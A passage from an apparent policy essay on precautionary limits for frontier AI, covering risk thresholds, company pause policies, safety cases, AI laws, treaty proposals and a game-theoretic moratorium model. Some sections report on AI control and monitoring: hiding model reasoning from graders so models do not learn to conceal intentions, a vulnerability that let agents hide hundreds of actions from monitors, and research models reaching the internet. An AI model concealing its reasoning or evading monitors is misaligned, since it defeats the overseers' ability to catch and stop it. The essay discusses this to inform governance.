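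Britain's Health and Safety Executive is stricter about accidents that kill many people at once. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) allows an industrial activity to expose a member of the public to at most a one in 10,000 risk of death a year, and regards one in a million as broadly acceptable. But it treats an accident that could kill 50 people as intolerable if its chance is above one in 5,000 a year, or 0.01 expected deaths a year. At the same number of expected deaths, the limit for an accident that could kill eight billion people would be about one in 800 billion a year.

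That last figure comes from applying a rule for factories far beyond its purpose. AGI could also bring much larger benefits than a factory, and people often accept more risk for more benefit. Even so, someone who proposes a 1% limit for AGI should explain why AGI deserves a far looser standard than a reactor.

A strict enough limit on risk could turn shifting the burden of proof into prohibition. A safety case can contain a flaw, as the argument for the Brookhaven collider did. If reviewers put the chance of a fundamental flaw at 1%, and the risk of catastrophe given such a flaw at 1%, the overall risk is at least one in 10,000. To meet a limit of one in a million, they would need to be at least 99.99% sure that the case was sound, which is hard to imagine for the first AGI. A 1% limit would be much easier to meet, but it would allow a risk equivalent to 80 million deaths.

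A government also has to specify which models need a safety case. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI suggests basing this partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits perplexity is difficult to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Two models with the same score could therefore differ greatly in what they can do, so a government would need other tests as well.

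### Does safety research need frontier models?

Some developers argue that strict precaution would be self-defeating, because researchers can't learn to control powerful systems without building them. This is partly true. Bengio and colleagues say that new capabilities can appear without anyone programming them, and that developers often discover them only after release. Some kinds of reliability also get worse as models grow. A researcher who studied only small models could therefore miss the most important problems.

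Without training larger models, researchers can still learn a lot from existing ones, including how to detect deception and how to contain a system that tries to escape. Bengio and colleagues add that more computing power will not by itself solve the main safety problems. If so, a halt to larger training runs would leave plenty of useful work to do.

A company can continue some of this safety research during a pause, as OpenAI did. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold in August 2026 while it trained and tested smaller models to learn how they behaved and whether its safeguards worked. It also moved safety and alignment work to its new secure systems first. OpenAI acknowledged that the security requirements had delayed its frontier research.

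Researchers may eventually learn all they can from existing models. A burden-shifting regulator could then allow a slightly larger model if the developer had good evidence that it could contain that model. Smaller steps would make the evidence from the last model a better guide to the next. A prohibitive regulator would find this harder to accept, because even a small step might go wrong. The objection therefore counts more against prohibition than against burden-shifting.

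Who controls the larger model also matters. A company that trains it for safety research has a strong incentive to sell it afterward. A regulator could reduce that incentive by approving the model for research only and requiring a new safety case before any other use.

### What Anthropic has promised and done

Frontier safety policies are companies' own rules for keeping the risks of their most advanced models acceptable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have such a policy.

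Anthropic's original policy, from that year, was burden-shifting because the company promised to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now relies mainly on risk reports and plans for improving safety, so it is closer to the weak version.

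The exception could easily apply most of the time, because in a close race Anthropic could keep going under its policy for as long as its rivals did. Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

In November 2026, Anthropic nevertheless postponed the initial training of its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision, and that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that the company also moved more than 100 employees to safety and security work and fixed over 18,000 security issues.

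This resembles burden-shifting because training waits for better safeguards. But Anthropic set the standard itself and will judge whether it has met it. Amodei also says that he thinks safe AI is possible and that the company would stop if it came to believe otherwise, which puts the burden of proof on showing that safety is impossible.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, the six-week delay gives up about as much progress as a 12-week delay would have a year before. Anthropic's shares still rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which is weak evidence that a slowdown need not be commercially ruinous.

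Anthropic has also begun waiting 14 days before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, as a precaution against automated AI research getting out of control. Two weeks is long enough for extra tests, but probably too short for outsiders to review a safety case hundreds of pages long.

### OpenAI's pauses and safety cases

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. If a model reaches the "High" level, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, it must do so during development too, even if it never intends to release the model. These rules shift the burden of proof to OpenAI, but OpenAI decides what "sufficiently" means, and its leaders may reject the advice of the internal group that recommends safeguards.

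The Hugging Face break-in showed that waiting until release to take precautions could be too late. OpenAI immediately restricted research models that could run code or reach the internet. It also paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning, the stage of training where a model learns from rewards, of models it planned to release. It paused again in September after a research model gained limited internet access. It resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

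After both pauses, OpenAI resumed work only once it had strengthened its safeguards, much as a burden-shifting rule would require. But it paused after its models had already reached outside systems, and such a rule would have required evidence of safety before that could happen.

OpenAI moved closer to that on 28 September, when its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because OpenAI doubts that developers can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

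Under these guidelines, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone outside the team that wrote a safety case must look for flaws in it and write a dissenting report. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any of them can veto the training run. Giving each of them a veto stops more dangerous runs but also more safe ones, which is a sensible trade when a run could endanger everyone. But the reviewers all work for the same company, so they may share blind spots and an interest in going ahead.

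OpenAI also tries to protect the evidence its safety cases depend on. Many models write out their reasoning, and monitors read it for signs of cheating. If the automated graders that score a model in training could see this reasoning, the model might learn to hide its intentions to get a better score. OpenAI therefore recommends that graders not see it, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains.

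The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models, including by OpenAI's own staff. That was a serious omission, because companies automate AI research by using models internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, partly filled the gap by requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every internal research task in which a model acts as an agent, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

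The same system, Control Room, can stop a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room fails, frontier research models can't run until it works again. Deciding to intervene can take much longer. In August, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a possible problem. If the alert was among the most serious, staff then had 30 minutes to show it was a false alarm or pause the work. A fast model could do a lot of damage in an hour. The monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covered, which is expensive but plainly affordable for a company that keeps training larger models.

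Independent review remains the weakest part. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. Outsiders can find flaws in OpenAI's safety arguments, but OpenAI still decides whether to go ahead.

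### What AI laws require

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, and its strictest rules apply to those that could pose "systemic" risks, a category that includes loss of control. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order them to restrict or withdraw a model.

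The Act mostly follows the weak version of precaution. Developers must take protective measures without waiting for proof of catastrophe, but they don't need the Commission's permission to train or release a model. The Act's voluntary code of practice comes closer to shifting the burden of proof onto developers. Companies that sign it agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Each company proposes its own standard of acceptability, so the code sets no common limit on expected deaths.

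The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. This protects harmless academic work, but it makes the law less useful against dangers that arise in the laboratory. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its duties under European and Californian law, applies mainly to models it has released. It covers internal use only when a model might get around human oversight.

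California's law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both laws follow the weak version of the precautionary principle. They give officials and the public more information about the danger, but a company that publishes and follows its framework can still train a more powerful model without first convincing anyone outside the company that the model is safe.

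New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill that would have banned releasing any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 or more deaths. The final law dropped this ban. Even the ban would not have shifted the burden of proof, because the state would have had to show in court that the risk was unreasonable. It also applied only to release, so a company could have trained the same model and used it to automate its own research.

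## Proposals to pace, pause or prohibit frontier development

Pacing means slowing AI development by agreement. A pause stops it for a time, and a prohibition bans it until certain conditions are met. Campaigners, AI employees and company heads have proposed versions of all three since 2023, but governments have agreed to much less.

| Proposal | What would stop | Trigger | Who decides | Burden of proof | What lets work resume |
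|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause (March 2023) | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | Immediate | Companies, or governments if companies refuse | Mostly on developers, but the pause has an end date | Six months pass |
| Superintelligence ban (October 2025) | Developing superintelligence | Immediate | Not specified | On those who want to build it | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
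| Draft treaty (November 2025) | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | The treaty takes effect | At first, the United States and China | On those who want to resume | Years of success in alignment, among other conditions |
| AI employees' letter (July 2026) | Nothing yet | A later decision to slow down | Governments, starting with the United States | Not specified | Not specified |
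| Amodei's plan (September 2026) | No whole category of work, but progress would slow | Capabilities outrun safety work | Companies in democracies, then governments | Partly on developers, with outside evaluators | Safety work catches up |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Nothing | None | Each company | Unchanged | Nothing to resume |
| US-China dialogue (autumn 2026) | Nothing | A serious incident would trigger a warning | Both governments | Unchanged | Nothing to resume |

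The proposals of 2026 are more modest than the earlier ones, but the people behind them have much more control over what happens to AI.

### The 2023 letter

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published an open letter asking developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues report in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). The signatories wanted developers to use the time to write shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused to pause.

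No major developer paused. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, within four months. But governments started to pay attention. In October, President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the American government, and in November, 28 countries signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that raised concerns about catastrophic risks. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute the same month. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. It is hard to know how much of the government action the letter caused, since ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject.

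Companies would easily have known when the pause ended, but the end date was unrelated to safety. The six months would have ended in September 2023, before the British institute existed to do any testing.

### A ban with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on superintelligence with no fixed end date. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The statement has 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by another campaign group.

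This is a strong form of the precautionary principle, because people who want to build superintelligence must first convince scientists. It also requires public support, which addresses the separate claim that the decision belongs to humanity. But the statement leaves open who would impose the ban, how anyone would enforce it, and who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

The proposal also bans superintelligence without banning AGI. A company could legally build a system that did AI research as well as its own staff, as long as it went no further. If that system could design a superintelligence within weeks, the ban would depend on the company's restraint when breaking the rule was easiest.

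### What a treaty would require

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) try to show what such a ban could look like. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. Their draft agreement would stop development before anyone built an AGI that could automate AI research.

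The main limit is on the number of calculations used to train a model. Training runs above 10²⁴ calculations would be illegal, runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Some existing models exceed the limit, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train another one on that scale.

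To enforce the limit, governments would locate the world's AI chips and inspect them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading chip of recent years, outside a monitored facility. By a rough estimate, 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need several years to perform 10²⁴ calculations, so someone who hid a few chips could not quickly train a forbidden model.

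The draft also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues concede is normally a bad idea. They include the restriction because better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given capability to about a third each year. At that rate, a training run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 14 in six years, few enough to own without inspection. A single invention can also produce roughly two years of such progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by an estimated factor of 7.2. Research on narrow systems such as self-driving cars would remain legal.

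The halt might last for decades. Possible conditions for ending it include a record of solving alignment problems over several years, agreement that the methods work, controls against misuse, and a cautious development project under worldwide monitoring. World leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks of their proposal. People would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Inspections could expose secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers. The researchers accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable.

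Whether that is enough to justify a decades-long halt depends partly on whose lives count. If AGI would end nearly all deaths and only people alive today matter, each year of delay must cut the risk by about 0.8 percentage points to be worthwhile. A 20-year halt would have to cut it by roughly 16 points, which is more than the entire 10% risk. If narrower AI could prevent half of those deaths, an eight-point cut would be enough. A supporter of a very long halt therefore needs to count future people, believe that the risk is well above 10%, or doubt that AGI would save so many lives.

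The United States and China are unlikely to sign this draft soon, so it comes with a staged plan. Countries would first share information and build confidence in one another, then add stricter measures as political support grew. Arms control has often developed this way. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit their nuclear missiles. If AI keeps advancing at close to its present speed, nine years could be far too long.

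### From pausing to pacing

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies published a much more modest request, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worried that companies might soon automate AI research and lose the ability to understand or control the results, while competition prevented any company or country from slowing down alone.

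The signatories included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in a week earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026).

The letter does not call for a slowdown, and its signatories disagree about whether they want one. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a planned response to a panicked one. Leo Gao of OpenAI, by contrast, wrote that people must coordinate to slow down if they want to survive. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence that insiders agree on a remedy, though it is good evidence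 that they expect trouble.

Amodei (2026) went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. He had become more worried because AI was starting to help build its successors, and because of the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his warning that, within six to 12 months, more capable agents could take over large networks of computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

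His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check its training and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

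Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent the time on alignment, but he does not want to halt training. His plan sets a burden of proof somewhere between the weak version of precaution and the burden-shifting one. Evaluators could catch a company breaking its promises, but a company could keep promises that were too weak and still build something dangerous.

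Sam Altman agreed and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also endorsed the idea, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold finished capabilities from the public. Withholding them would be a much weaker precaution, and it would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during a test.

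Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing down. A leading company might well gain from rules that keep every company in its current position. This is a good reason to have someone else write the rules, and by November Amodei was proposing legislation. But the slowdown itself shouldn't be rejected just because the company proposing it might benefit.

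### What governments have agreed to

In the White House accord of September 2026, technology leaders promised to police themselves. The accord is not legally binding and does not commit anyone to train models more slowly.

The same month, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* gives its aims as avoiding misunderstandings, sharing ways to test advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and creating a direct channel for reporting serious incidents.

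After Trump and Xi Jinping met in China in November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement. Without a text, neither side can point to what the other promised. Still, if an American model accidentally attacked Chinese computers, a working communication channel could help persuade Beijing that the attack was unintended. The draft treaty's staged plan begins with this kind of measure.

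The American government is firmly against going much further. In November, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. He called the technology "almost completely good" but also said "we have to watch it". He believes that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

There is a serious argument behind this position. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up only about six months into an American pause. The United States would give up its lead, and the world would soon face much the same danger from a different developer. Restrictions would also have definite drawbacks now, while their later benefits are uncertain.

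These are much stronger arguments against a pause by the United States alone than against a joint pause with China. If both countries slowed down and could check on each other, the United States could keep most of its lead. The administration might answer that China would cheat, so its position depends largely on whether verification can work.

### Caution without a pause, and a pause without precaution

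Someone can believe AGI calls for extreme caution and still oppose a pause. One alternative is staged permission, in which developers take small steps and must show that each is safe before taking the next. Work continues as long as they meet the standard. People who distrust the heads of AI companies may prefer this because it gives regulators something to check every few months, instead of leaving them to negotiate the end of a worldwide halt.

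Another alternative is Bostrom's "swift to harbor, slow to berth" strategy, in which developers pause briefly, and only once there is an AGI to study.

Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. If governments wait too long, AI chips will have spread to more places, and governments will have to control the use of a dangerous system as well as the training of new ones, which would require more intrusive inspections. This is a strong objection to a plan that relies on stopping at the last moment. It is weaker against staged permission, which lets a regulator refuse the next step much earlier, but only if the steps are small enough for evidence from one to apply to the next.

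People can also want a pause for reasons that have little to do with precaution about extinction. A trade unionist might be sure that AGI will obey its owners and still want ten years for workers to find new jobs. Someone who cares about democracy might want time for a vote. Scher and colleagues expect some people who don't worry about misalignment to support a halt because it would prevent war, misuse or a dangerous concentration of power.

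These supporters might disagree about when the pause should end. If researchers solved alignment next year, a person worried only about extinction could accept AGI at once, while the trade unionist would still want the remaining nine years of the pause.

### Would rivals stop?

The most common objection to a pause is that competitors would not stop. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned in 2025 that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It noted that Alibaba's chief executive had just announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment.

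Rendall and colleagues argue that racing is itself dangerous for the United States, which could lose the race, start a war or lose control of what it builds. A race could start a war because AI might let one side find the other's nuclear submarines or block its missiles. Even a mistaken fear of this could make a government quicker to attack in a crisis. States can count missiles but struggle to compare AI systems, so both sides might expect to win. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims.

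Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, American talk of a race could help create one. Alibaba's plan is some evidence against their view, but a company's announcement to investors isn't national policy.

### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues use game theory to argue that a purely selfish state could have good reason to join a moratorium. Their model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, and each chooses once between racing and pausing. The winner has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence if it raced, and no chance if it paused.

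A safe win is worth 1. A state that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. W is 0 if the loser does just as well as the winner, and 1 if the winner takes everything. Losing control costs both states C, whichever of them caused it. A state's expected payoff is:

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

Here s is the chance that the state avoids catastrophe if it wins, and r is the chance that its rival does if the rival wins. Each is 1 if that state pauses and 0.85 if it races. A state is more likely to win if it has a technical lead or if it races while the other pauses.

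Suppose the two states are equally advanced, the winner takes everything, and people know fairly well what it takes to build superintelligence. A state that races alone then has an 82% chance of winning. The formula gives each state these payoffs:

| Cost of losing control (C) | Both pause | Race while the rival pauses | Pause while the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
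| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 0.28, although each would have got 0.50 if both had paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma that critics of a moratorium have in mind.

When C is 3, a state should do whatever its rival does. Neither gains by cheating if each trusts the other to pause, but both race if either expects the other to race. Diplomacy and inspections can therefore change the result without changing the payoffs, which they could not do if C were 1.

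When C is 10, pausing is slightly better even against a rival that races, because speeding up would increase the danger to the state itself. The changes occur when C is about 1.6 and about 8.9.

In the model, a wider technical lead makes it easier for the leader to pause but harder to persuade the country behind to do the same. Suppose the frontrunner would win 95% of the time if both states made the same choice. It can pause whatever the laggard does, but the laggard has little chance unless it races, so it will race unless C is above about 3.9. This complicates Amodei's plan, because he wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips as well as seek its cooperation.

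Two other changes make a moratorium easier. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, equally advanced states can sustain a joint pause once C is above about 0.8 instead of 1.6. Rendall and colleagues mention the view that espionage would soon wipe out any lead, which would reduce the winner's advantage. Greater uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence also helps, because it makes sprinting less likely to decide the winner.

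The assumed 15% risk is higher than many estimates of extinction risk, though Roussel and colleagues apply it to a wider range of catastrophes. With a 3% risk, equally advanced states would need a C of about 3.3 to sustain a joint pause. A government that took extinction seriously could still easily meet this higher threshold.

### What the model leaves out

The model shows that a moratorium isn't always against a state's interests, but not that the United States and China are in a position where one would work. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that it has only two players and one decision, and that real governments have rivals at home and elections to win. A president who expects most of the costs of a race to fall after his term may act as if C were low. The model's race also ends when one side builds superintelligence, whereas in reality the other side could carry on and build its own.

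The model also assumes that a pause makes superintelligence completely safe and causes no delay. If both states pause, each still has its usual chance of winning safely. In reality, a ten-year pause could still fail to solve alignment, and people would die during the wait. Both problems make a real moratorium less attractive than the one in the table.

The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors hold positions at FLI, which campaigns for a ban. Neither affects the algebra, but both are reasons to look carefully at the claim that governments increasingly fear losing control. Most of the evidence for it comes from 2023 and 2024, before Trump returned to office. *The Selfish Moratorium*, the researchers' own summary from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain more from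 racing. It adds that trust and verification problems could prevent a moratorium even if both sides wanted one.

A working atomic bomb was mainly a danger to its target, but a superintelligence could work exactly as designed and still escape its developers' control. A government that won the race to build one would then be among the first to suffer.

### Could inspectors catch a cheat?

Large training runs are hard to hide because they need a great deal of electricity and thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make. Under the draft treaty, governments would combine supply records, intelligence, inspections and whistleblower reports. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips at first, because remote methods of checking their use are still immature.

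Existing chips are the weak point because a country that had hidden enough of them could train a dangerous model, even if new production soon made them a small share of the world's total. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to track down the old chips as well. They expect the United States and China to suspect each other of hiding some, whatever each declares.

Research is harder to inspect than hardware. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to the most advanced work, so governments could interview them and protect those who report violations. These measures work better for large projects than for small ones. Suppose each person on a secret project has a 0.5% chance a year of reporting it, independently of the others. A project with 1,000 people has a 99% chance of exposure within a year, but one with 50 people has only a 22% chance. If better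 methods allow smaller teams to build dangerous systems, inspectors will miss more of them.

Amodei's embedded evaluators would help monitor companies that admit them, but they could not find a secret military laboratory. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* notes that Amodei recognises how difficult it would be to verify compliance by authoritarian states.

Verification can work without being perfect. If Chinese leaders thought a secret project had a 90% chance of exposure and would restart the race, they might decide not to attempt one. But a single undetected project could cause a catastrophe, so a treaty about superintelligence would need a higher detection rate than one about weapons that a country has to build in large numbers. Inspections are most likely to work if they start early, while dangerous training still requires a large, visible site.

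### Who would control the enforcers?

Inspecting chips and restricting research would give governments powers they could abuse. A ministry with a list of every AI researcher could use it to harass critics. The draft treaty would also put the United States and China in charge at first, without giving a farmer in Bolivia any say in when the restrictions ended.

Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous. If a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, perhaps one to ten people could control the most powerful technology in history. They note that governments already inspect nuclear sites, control exports and restrict some nuclear research. They suggest narrow legal powers, shared control and openness as safeguards.

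Their comparison is persuasive if the alternative is a superintelligence in the hands of a few people. It is much less persuasive if superintelligence is a long way off, because people would have accepted the surveillance for little benefit. An expiry date for the inspection powers could limit how long the surveillance lasts. Monitoring large data centres is far less intrusive than monitoring home computers. Scher and colleagues call monitoring home computers immoral, which is another reason they want to stop research that would make them dangerous.

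Enforcement would start with diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and countries could then disrupt a forbidden project by other means. That might work against a small state, but it would be extremely dangerous against the United States or China because both have nuclear weapons. No outside body could safely force either to comply, so the treaty would last only as long as both governments wanted it.

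### What accumulates during a pause

If chips and methods keep improving while large training runs stop, developers could make a sudden leap when the pause ends. This is one of Bostrom's reasons for thinking a pause could backfire, and it applies particularly to short pauses. Methods usually improve enough in six months that developers need about 40% less computing power for the same result. A company that spent the six-month pause proposed in 2023 improving its methods and saving its computing power could have made up much of the lost time.

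The draft treaty restricts research on AI methods but lets countries keep their chips and produce more under monitoring. People could therefore keep using today's AI, but a country that abandoned the treaty could quickly start a huge training run. If governments instead dismantled chips and chip factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them, giving others much longer to respond. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive option because they thought it politically easier, and they admit they may have struck the wrong balance.

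Ending the pause gradually would also reduce the danger of a sudden jump in capabilities. Regulators could raise the limit on training a little at a time and study each new generation of models before allowing the next. This would work only if companies that had waited years for a fast restart accepted a gradual one.

### How supporters could win a ban

The model by Roussel and colleagues suggests that campaigners should focus on convincing governments that losing control would be terrible for the country that caused it. Appeals to the good of humanity may move voters, but a selfish government will respond to a danger to itself. Evidence from real incidents would probably persuade officials more than surveys of experts, because officials can investigate what happened.

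Campaigners also have to decide how much to ask for. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi attributes the July letter's broad support partly to the way it separated preparing to slow down from slowing down now. The letter also avoided the word "pause" and did not spell out the full danger. People could sign without agreeing about the risk of extinction, or even that a slowdown would ever be necessary.

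Such a broad coalition may split when somebody has to use the tools. Sawyer and Gao both signed the letter, but they might well vote differently on an actual slowdown. Companies could also cite their support for pacing to argue that a ban is unnecessary. Campaigners who want a prohibition therefore have reason to support the preparations while continuing to call openly for a ban.

In November 2026, the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Warnings from people who build AI are useful to campaigners because those people have a financial reason to say the opposite. But Wang wanted researchers to depart from the "default path",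 which is a much weaker request than a ban.

Because the American president opposes a ban, its supporters are more likely to make progress on the early steps toward one. Governments could start recording where large numbers of AI chips are, and agree on how to report incidents, without first deciding whether development should stop. Enforcing a halt would require both, and chip records will become harder to compile each year as more chips spread around the world.
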